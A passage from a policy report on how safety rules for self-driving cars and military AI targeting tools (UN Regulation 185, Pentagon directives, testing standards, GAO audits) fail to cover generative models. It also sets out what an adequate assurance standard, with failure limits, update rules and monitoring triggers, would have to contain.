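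The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It will then apply in every member country that has not objected or asked for more time. It is numbered 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

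The second set of rules is a Global Technical Regulation under a different treaty, which the United States has joined. A country that votes for such a regulation must consider putting it into national law but may decide against it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the Global Technical Regulation requires a manufacturer to have a company-wide safety management system, write a safety case and monitor its vehicles after they enter service. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules set no single performance figure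 that would prove this.

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the regulation's approach as technology-neutral, so a generative planner is as eligible as any other. It is again hard to provide evidence that the planner is safe. Draft guidance explains how a manufacturer can show that its simulator is credible, but according to GlobalAutoRegs it adds no obligations. A car that drives well also produces few real failures to check a simulator against.

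Without a common figure, national authorities may also judge similar safety cases differently. Members of the treaty behind Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, so one lenient authority could let a planner with weak safety evidence into many countries. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, supports the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

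### Self-certification in the United States

No American official approves a car's driving software before the car goes on sale. Under a 1966 law, makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These binding standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well a computer drives in traffic. Federal law would allow a company to replace its planner with a generative model without showing anyone its test results. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk, as with any other defect.

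NHTSA also requires crash reports, under an order it first issued in 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone died or needed hospital treatment, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies that run fully automated vehicles must also report lesser crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

These reports made the study by Teoh and colleagues possible, but the order does not require companies to report mileage and lets them ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential. Even if a company complies fully, outsiders may be unable to tell whether crashes became more common after it introduced a new planner.

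### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive binds the armed forces, but it is department policy, not a statute, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without Congress.

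The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must build it so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

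The directive also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and testers must check it again after changes. Generative models fit this requirement badly because testers can measure how often a model was right on a test range, but have no established way to predict its behaviour when an enemy tries something new. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, they might also have to repeat the testing almost every month.

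A larger gap is in the definition of a weapon. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous and normally does not need the senior review, even if software found and ranked those targets. A separate planning tool such as Maven may not count as a weapon system at all. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The directive would then cover language models that nominate targets. At present, its strictest safeguards may not apply to them.

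In June, Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. CSIS calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to use the update to tighten terms that people routinely confuse, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The latest public text still appears to be the one from January 2023, so the department has probably either missed the deadline or not published the new version.

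### Less scrutiny when a person decides

MIL-STD-882E is the Pentagon's general standard for system safety. It dates from 2012, was amended in 2023, and binds a contractor when the contract includes it. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. They seldom have a sound basis for estimating the probability of a software failure, so for software they consider how much control it has instead of probability. The table shows what the standard requires when an error could kill.

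| Role of the software | Work required |
|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety tests |
| Controls something dangerous, but a person or another system has time to intervene | The same |
| Is one of several safeguards, so that other things must also fail | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety tests |
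| Supplies information that helps a person decide | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety tests |
| Has no effect on safety | None |

A developer can't properly meet the requirement to analyse code when the software is a generative model, for the same reason as under ISO 26262.

A language model that only recommends targets would probably count as supplying information, because an officer makes the decision. Its developers could then skip the analysis of design and code. Skipping it makes sense if the officer usually catches the model's errors, but the radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues often followed wrong advice, regardless of their experience. A classification that relied less on the officer to catch errors would set stricter requirements for the software.

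It is also debatable whether a mistaken strike counts as an accident under the standard, which covers unintentional death and injury. An aircrew that destroys a school it believes is a barracks intends to hit the building but not to kill children. A safety team that read the definition narrowly could leave such errors to the lawyers and targeting staff.

### A test manual without generative AI

The clearest gap in the Pentagon's rules is in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, meaning tests of whether a system works in realistic conditions. The manual is binding and took effect on 9 December 2024, but it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until suitable test procedures mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Most current language models are excluded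 on two grounds, because they are generative and their developers also use reinforcement learning to train them.

For other AI, the manual requires several things that would help with generative models:

- Testers keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. It includes unfamiliar and erroneous inputs and grows over time.
- They test the model as part of the complete system, together with the people who will use it.
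- They study the consequences of possible errors, and continue testing after the system enters service.

The exclusion does not exempt generative models from all testing. The Department of Defense's general instruction on testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers the department's systems whatever software they contain. But testers who follow it have no binding procedure for problems such as invented sources or advice that changes with the wording of a question.

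Guidance covers some of what the standards leave out, but it does not require a project to reach a particular result. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development, and a second Department of Defense (2025) guidebook covers autonomous systems. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has its own test frameworks, which it describes as a first step towards more detailed guidance. The standard testing methods that Trump ordered in June could eventually close the gap, if they cover generative models and the department makes them compulsory.

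The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for aircraft products that contain machine learning. The draft is similarly limited to models that engineers train by supervised learning and freeze before installation. Developers define the conditions in which the model will work, show that their data cover those conditions, and check that the software on the aircraft behaves like the model they tested.

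A generative planner that learned only by imitating recorded drives might fit a rule like this, since each recording supplies a known answer. A general language model probably would not, because it is pretrained on internet text and then tuned through trial and reward.

An aircraft maker cannot sell a design until an authority certifies it, so a technology stays out of critical functions until there is an accepted method of assuring it. The Pentagon, by contrast, can field a generative model without the tests in its manual on testing AI, because the manual does not cover such models.

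### British policy and the talks in Geneva

Britain's equivalent policy, JSP 936, has no such exclusion. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024, and it binds the ministry's staff. The policy applies five ethical principles from 2022. Two of them require that the people responsible for an AI system understand it to an appropriate degree and that the system be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, and designated officers oversee responsible use across the ministry.

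The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) treats good governance as fundamental, while repeating a government commitment to "world-leading innovation in autonomous systems". The policy's principles of reliability and understanding set no numerical threshold. A project team could report that a language model is right 95 per cent of the time, and the policy would leave officials to decide whether that makes a targeting tool demonstrably reliable. Testers can at least measure the error rate, but nobody can yet explain how a large model reached a particular answer, so the principle of understanding is harder to satisfy unless officials interpret "appropriate" generously.

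International rules are much further off. Experts have two years to draft rules for autonomous weapons, following a decision in Geneva on 21 November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported, and the rules may not be binding. The experts also have no agreed definition to start from, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in March. If they adopt one like the Pentagon's, the rules will cover a drone that picks its own targets but not a language model that writes the target list for a human commander.

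Existing law already applies to generative AI in both weapons and self-driving cars. Parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether each new weapon would be lawful to use, and the United States, which is not a party, conducts legal reviews under its own policy. But a lawyer cannot judge a weapon's effects without evidence of how it will behave, so these reviews depend on tests that are missing for generative models.

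### What GAO found in ten projects

The best public evidence on whether developers follow the rules comes from GAO, the audit office of Congress, which asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO published its review on 14 October 2026, but the answers date from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

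Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The other four are more worrying, because the purpose of a hazard analysis is to find risks, and a tool for use in military operations is unlikely to have none. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six "tenets" of responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and monitoring. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

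Other answers were better. All ten organisations had taken at least one governance step, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Some projects were still at an early stage. GAO cautions that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. The survey also predates Hegseth's January strategy, so it cannot show how that strategy has changed practice.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that "it's not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). It is therefore not quite right to call the four projects non-compliant. The weakness is partly in the policy itself, because the department never made its main AI principles compulsory for every project. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, but that requirement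 does not cover planning tools that do not count as weapons.

The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. GAO writes that under the January strategy, the term includes using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. By that definition, a contract that removed a vendor's restrictions would count as progress regardless of the model's error rate.

In February, seven of the ten posts in the division that promotes responsible AI were vacant, and officials thought it unlikely that the division would fill them. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four organisations told GAO that working together could have helped them in that period. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026, EconoTimes reports. In August 2025 the department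 moved the AI office, which oversees responsible AI, under the same under secretary who now convenes the Barrier Removal Board. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

### Fewer people to test weapons

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work before troops receive them. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops.

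The office had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and the memo left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Scanlon reports a steeper cut in civilian posts, from 126 to 30, because that count covers authorised positions, some of which were evidently vacant. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year.

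GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they now had to assess more weapons, or weapons outside their expertise. Stopping work under one contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The office's workload has shrunk too. It had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and later removed 90, according to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department had cancelled or merged some of these, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. If nothing joined the list, 46 people were left with 83 programmes, or about 1.8 each. That is almost the same as before the cuts, but only because half of the programmes no longer get independent scrutiny. The average also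 does not account for the loss of contractors and specialists.

Fast-track programmes get the least oversight. Scanlon reports that by February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a route meant to field new weapons quickly, even though it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Its staff fear that the armed services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee these programmes. New AI weapons are likely to take the fast route because their makers want to field them before the models go out of date.

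Some problems predate the cuts. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's test policies did not fully follow good product development practices, such as involving testers early and repeatedly collecting user feedback. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that GAO made 13 recommendations and that the department accepted seven in full and five in part.

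### Gaps in the text and gaps in compliance

The table below lists things an organisation could do with a generative model while fully complying with a rule. These are gaps in the text of the rules, so stricter enforcement would not close them.

| Rule | What full compliance would still allow |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A planner that drives into danger with no part malfunctioning |
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | A level of risk that the maker has chosen and an assessor accepts |
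| US federal vehicle rules | A new planner on public roads with no prior evidence of how well it drives |
| Directive 3000.09 | A language model that ranks targets without a senior review |
| MIL-STD-882E | Less analysis of a model's design because an officer reads its output |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | A generative model in service without the operational tests required of other AI |

The first gap matters less than the others because ISO 21448 is meant to fill it. Regulation 185 would narrow the gap in pre-market evidence in the countries that apply it. The last three gaps are worse in combination for targeting tools, because a language model that advises an officer can fall outside the requirements for senior review, fuller software analysis and AI test procedures all at once, even though each rule is defensible on its own.

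Better wording does not help a project whose managers do not know whether anyone will monitor it, so failures of compliance need a different remedy. The lapses that GAO found have much to do with staffing and authority. Extending the AI test manual to generative models would at first worsen the staff shortage, because the office that wrote the manual would have to develop the new procedures and oversee their use with about half the staff it had when it issued the original.

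## What an adequate assurance standard would have to contain

New staff would also need better rules to apply. Six requirements recur among the many that campaigners, safety engineers and legislators have proposed. A developer would have to define a bounded task, state how often the system may fail, give evidence for a specific version of the model, and seek approval again after each update. Someone would have to monitor the system in use and withdraw it if it failed too often. An independent assessor would need the power to refuse approval.

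### A failure rate for a defined task

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes the strictest accuracy requirement. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) calls on Congress to keep AI out of defence systems unless it is right 99.999 per cent of the time ("five-digit accuracy"). The institute credits the figure to Craig Martell, a former head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and wants that office to work out how to measure it.

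Showing such accuracy with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 trials without an error. Human analysts would fail the test too, since they identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time in the Pentagon's data.

The number also means little without a defined task. If one satellite image in 100,000 shows a missile launcher, software that always answers "no launcher" is 99.999 per cent accurate but never finds one. A driving planner that makes ten decisions a second and gets 99.999 per cent of them right makes an error every 2.8 hours on average. A usable limit must specify the failure and the unit, such as serious-injury crashes per million miles.

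Developers can already bound a task, and governments can set a limit at any time, but American legislators have mostly avoided setting one. Under the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, a car maker would have to argue that its driving system poses no "unreasonable risk", using its own acceptance criteria. A separate bill would require driverless trucks to perform at least as safely as human-driven vehicles, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, only a House committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2. The Eno Center for Transportation considers federal standards for driverless passenger cars unlikely in the current session (*Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*).

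Readiness levels are another way to define what a system must be able to do. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a New Lines Institute report (Carchidi, 2026), suggests that a US government working group consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels" for civilian safety-critical systems. They would measure whether a model can carry out an instruction by itself as circumstances change. Nobody has defined the levels yet. Each would have to apply to one task and one version of a system, not to a whole product, because a car's planner may be ready for dry streets but not for snow, and retraining may make it worse at either.

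Carchidi's minimum standard is that a system be accurate and deterministic, but meeting it does not make a neural network's errors predictable. Carchidi also wants $1.5 billion over five years for research that combines neural networks with explicit logic, in the hope of obtaining guarantees. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this combination removes the problem, because a logical conclusion is only as reliable as its premises, and a network would supply many of them.

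### Arguments that record their own weak points

The team that writes a safety case usually wants approval, so it tends to notice the evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is meant to counter this by requiring the team to search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and record its answer to each. A defeater for a car's cruise control might be that nobody has analysed the inner workings of the radar system it relies on.

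The team builds the argument for safety, attacks it, and then decides which remaining doubts it can accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to the risk of people misusing an AI model for cyberattacks. If a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the top claim fails. But the method does not set a threshold for how much confidence is enough, so practitioners have to choose one for each system.

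Counting answered doubts does not solve this. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 9|10 when a team has resolved nine of ten defeaters (doubts about the case), and points out that the score does not define how much confidence each answer adds. A team could raise its score by listing and answering trivial doubts while leaving open one that could invalidate the whole case.

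Experts may also disagree about which objections are any good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores that two safety experts had given to defeaters from a language model. For 75 objections to a cruise-control system, the experts gave the same score to the stated reason in 42 cases, or 56 per cent. Chance would have produced 57 per cent, given how often each expert used each score. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was therefore

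κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The best of the study's six comparisons reached 0.44. The experts scored how well the objections were put, not whether the cruise control was safe, but an assessor has to make much the same kind of judgement.

Alexander warns that nobody can tell from a finished document how much its writers learned about the system. An assessor therefore has to question the engineers and repeat some of their tests. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, where Alexander works, gives engineers six stages for building the safety case for a learned component, from scoping to deployment. It suits a pedestrian detector better than a language model, because engineers can write down what a detector must find.

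### Approval after an update

Test results apply to one version of a model, so the version has to stay fixed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the owner of an AI application often cannot ensure this, because an outside supplier may change the underlying model without notice. A buyer can avoid the problem by running its own copy. Cars already run their own copy of a network on an on-board computer, and the Pentagon runs its own copy of Claude, so developers can meet this requirement now.

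A rule for updates is harder to write. Lee and colleagues offer a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, the developer has to show that it followed a formal procedure for changes, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements taken during use stay within limits the developer set in advance.

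"Not significantly worse" is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the old version made 10 errors in 1,000 test cases and the new one makes 18. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.010 × 0.990 / 1,000 + 0.018 × 0.982 / 1,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The increase of 0.8 points is only 1.5 times that, so a statistician would not call it significant, and the update would pass with nearly twice the error rate. A smaller test would make it even easier to pass. A better rule sets a margin δ and accepts the update only if

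(e_new − e_old) + 1.645 × standard error < δ

where e_new and e_old are the two error rates. Here the left side is about 1.7 points, so the update fails if the margin is half a point. Lee and colleagues use a margin of this kind in another template, which compares an AI system with the people it replaces.

A system could still get worse in small steps. If ten updates each raise the error rate by 10 per cent, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original, so every version also has to meet the original limit.

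Developers can check for common errors within days, but rare ones take much longer. If the limit is 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new planner needs about 30 million miles without such a crash to show that it meets the limit. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, close to Waymo's recent pace, would need eight weeks. A fleet that drives a tenth as much would need almost a year and a half.

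Regulators have not yet settled any rule on system updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, updates are on a list of further work for the UN regulation. NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance on over-the-air updates, which Holland & Knight (2026) expects to cover safety management too. The SELF DRIVE Act would go further and require a safety case for each version of a driving system.

### Signs of trouble in use

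To deal with rare failures, Koopman proposes measuring the smaller claims a safety case depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensor may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the software or the safety case is probably wrong. Measuring that distance can reveal these problems before anyone is hurt.

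A trigger for withdrawal could work as follows. Suppose the safety case allows one breach of the one-metre rule in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the fleet has 50,000 encounters a week. At the allowed rate, the fleet would average five breaches a week. If the company must withdraw an update after any week with 12 or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If an update triples the true rate, the trigger has an 82 per cent chance of catching it in the first week. A count of injuries might take months to reveal the increase.

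Car companies can already count how often their systems fail. An armed force can count some of its model's failures, such as citing a report that doesn't exist or relying on old intelligence. But it often cannot count the most important failure, an attack on the wrong people, because nobody establishes who was in the building that was hit.

Aviation adds a duty to share what goes wrong. Airlines report incidents, investigators examine them, and the Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The model may overstate this benefit for neural networks, since retraining a network to fix one fault can introduce others.

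Similar reporting rules are taking shape for cars. The UN rules require makers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The SELF DRIVE Act would create a federal database of crashes and miles driven, which would let outsiders calculate each company's crash rate (PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*). Military secrecy rules out a public database of targeting errors, but a classified one could at least let commands learn from each other's mistakes.

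### An assessor who can refuse

The Future of Life Institute wants independent auditors with the authority to block the release of the most advanced general-purpose models, and would make developers prove that a model is suitable. The proposal covers general-purpose AI as a whole, but it would suit a targeting tool too.

The American bills on cars are much weaker. Smart Cities Dive reported that a draft Congress discussed in January would let carmakers certify their own safety cases. The version its sponsor introduced in February would require them to give a safety case to NHTSA only on request. Unless the agency asks for the case, it cannot find the weak points before the car is on the road.

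Governments could meet this requirement today without new research. They would have to pass a law and pay for enough qualified staff, which the Pentagon's test office now lacks.

### Two safety cases side by side

The table gives short safety cases for a driving planner and for a language model that nominates targets for human review. The limits are illustrative. The car's limit is about half of Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

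| | Driving planner | Target-nominating model |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On mapped city streets below 50 km/h, this version has at most 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles | For fixed military sites in one region, at most one nomination in 10,000 by this version leads to a strike on the wrong site |
| The system keeps to its task | Good evidence for streets and speed, weaker for floods and smoke | Good evidence, because software can reject sites outside the region |
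| Simple checks block some errors | Proof that the car can stop for any obstacle the guard detects | Software confirms that cited reports exist and that the site is not on a protected list |
| The model's remaining errors are rare enough | Some evidence from simulation and earlier versions | Some evidence from invented case files with known answers |
| Something else catches nearly all of those errors | **Fails:** nobody has shown that the guard's perception is good enough | **Fails:** nobody has shown that reviewers are good enough |

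Suppose the planner proposes a path that would seriously injure someone once in 10,000 miles. To meet the limit, the guard has to stop 999 of every 1,000 such paths. The stopping proof covers only what the guard detects, so the guard's success rate has to be confirmed by driving. That takes about 30 million miles, as many as confirming the top claim directly. The company therefore won't have this evidence when it applies for approval, although a large fleet could collect it afterwards.

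A search for defeaters would find another problem with the car's safety case. Robotaxis have blocked emergency crews, and the US transport department told developers in July that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Delaying an ambulance doesn't raise a car's own crash rate, so the top claim would need a second limit, on obstruction.

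For the targeting model, suppose one nomination in 100 is wrong, either because the model misread a report or because the report was out of date. Reviewers then have to catch 99 per cent of the wrong nominations to stay within the limit of one strike on the wrong site per 10,000 nominations. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists got 54 per cent of cases wrong after wrong advice. If reviewers did no better, about one nomination in 185 would lead to a strike on the wrong site, which is 54 times the limit.

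An armed force could test this claim in an exercise by planting 300 wrong nominations among correct ones. The reviewers would have to work at wartime speed without knowing which nominations were planted. If they caught all 300, testers could be 95 per cent confident that reviewers miss fewer than one in 100 wrong nominations under those conditions. The exercise would not establish how often the records behind real nominations are wrong, and an error of that kind was the first failure in Minab.

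Measuring agreement between the model and its reviewers would be easier but much less informative. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 invented bids, the rate of inconsistency was 2.8 per cent for a person and the model and 3.0 per cent for two people, both under the limit of 5 per cent. Agreement is a sensible measure for bids, which have no correct score. But it would not have detected an error that a model and an officer shared because both had consulted the old record of the Minab school.

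### What the four views would still dispute

Cummings would leave the burden of proof with the developer and allow no use until there was evidence for the failing claims. Hegseth in effect puts the burden on the testers, since his board can waive a test that delays a model. People who judge cars by their road record accept proof that arrives after release, so other road users share the risk while the proof accumulates. Like Cummings, supporters of guards expect proof from the developer, but mainly about the guard, so they would focus on the last row of the table.

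If automated cars were 20 per cent safer than people and replaced all human driving, they would prevent about 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. This is a strong reason to accept any improvement on the average driver. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be far too little, because the public would not tolerate 320 deaths a year in Germany from driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. Diess may be right about public opinion, but a regulator who waited for that standard would allow many deaths that less safe automated cars could have prevented.

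Comparing a targeting model with a tired analyst can mislead even if the figures are right. Suppose analysts nominate 100 targets a day and get two wrong, while a model nominates 1,000 and gets ten wrong. The model's error rate is half that of the analysts, but it produces five times as many wrong nominations. It may cause more harm than having no system at all, because many of the extra strikes would not have happened without it. A standard for targeting should therefore limit the total number of errors as well as the error rate.

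The Pentagon's supporters would add that a peacetime standard is too slow for war, and in some cases they are right to want a less demanding one. If missiles are approaching a ship, a defence that fails one time in 50 may be far better than none, and the crew bears much of the risk. The argument is weaker for a list of buildings to strike in a city, where the people at risk are civilians who gain nothing from the speed. War can be a reason to tolerate a higher failure rate, but commanders still need evidence of what that rate is. A standard could let a named official approve a higher limit for a fixed period while monitoring continues.

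### Whether a strict standard is a ban

Developers can object that a standard no large neural network can meet amounts to a ban. That objection is fair for the five-digit accuracy rule, which would exclude nearly every useful model and most human analysts, but less so for a standard whose limits depend on the potential harm. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish weak assurance, for about one failure in 1,000, from modest assurance at one in a million and strong assurance at one in a billion. A tool that drafts supply requests might need only weak assurance.

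Developers can also justify wider use in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. If a few vehicles will drive 100,000 hours in their first year, the maker needs confidence that they will be safe for only those hours, not for decades. Engineers who are already 95 per cent confident that the design has no faults can gain that confidence from 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, which 50 cars driving ten hours a day would complete in 20 days. The first year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second.

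The argument depends mostly on the earlier confidence. Without it, 10,000 good hours give only a one in 11 chance of 100,000 more. Koopman accepts bootstrapping when such confidence is justified, but objects to it when a company has only tests and accumulated miles. He adds that the first users face a higher risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the risk stays tolerable at every stage. They get the earlier confidence from examining the design, but consider such an examination infeasible for a neural network. The maker of a generative planner therefore has to get that confidence from a guard, a small area and slow streets. If those are not enough, a trained driver has to stay behind the wheel.

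A strict standard would therefore forbid some uses for now, such as a generative model that attacks targets in a city without review. It would also favour companies with large fleets, because they can collect evidence faster. But unlike under a ban, developers would know what evidence they need for approval. The maker of the targeting model in the table could start by running it alongside human staff who never act on its nominations, and then test whether reviewers catch the planted errors. Alexander wants laboratory research and common industry standards before generative AI controls anything safety-critical, and thinks the road there "will be, and should be, long".
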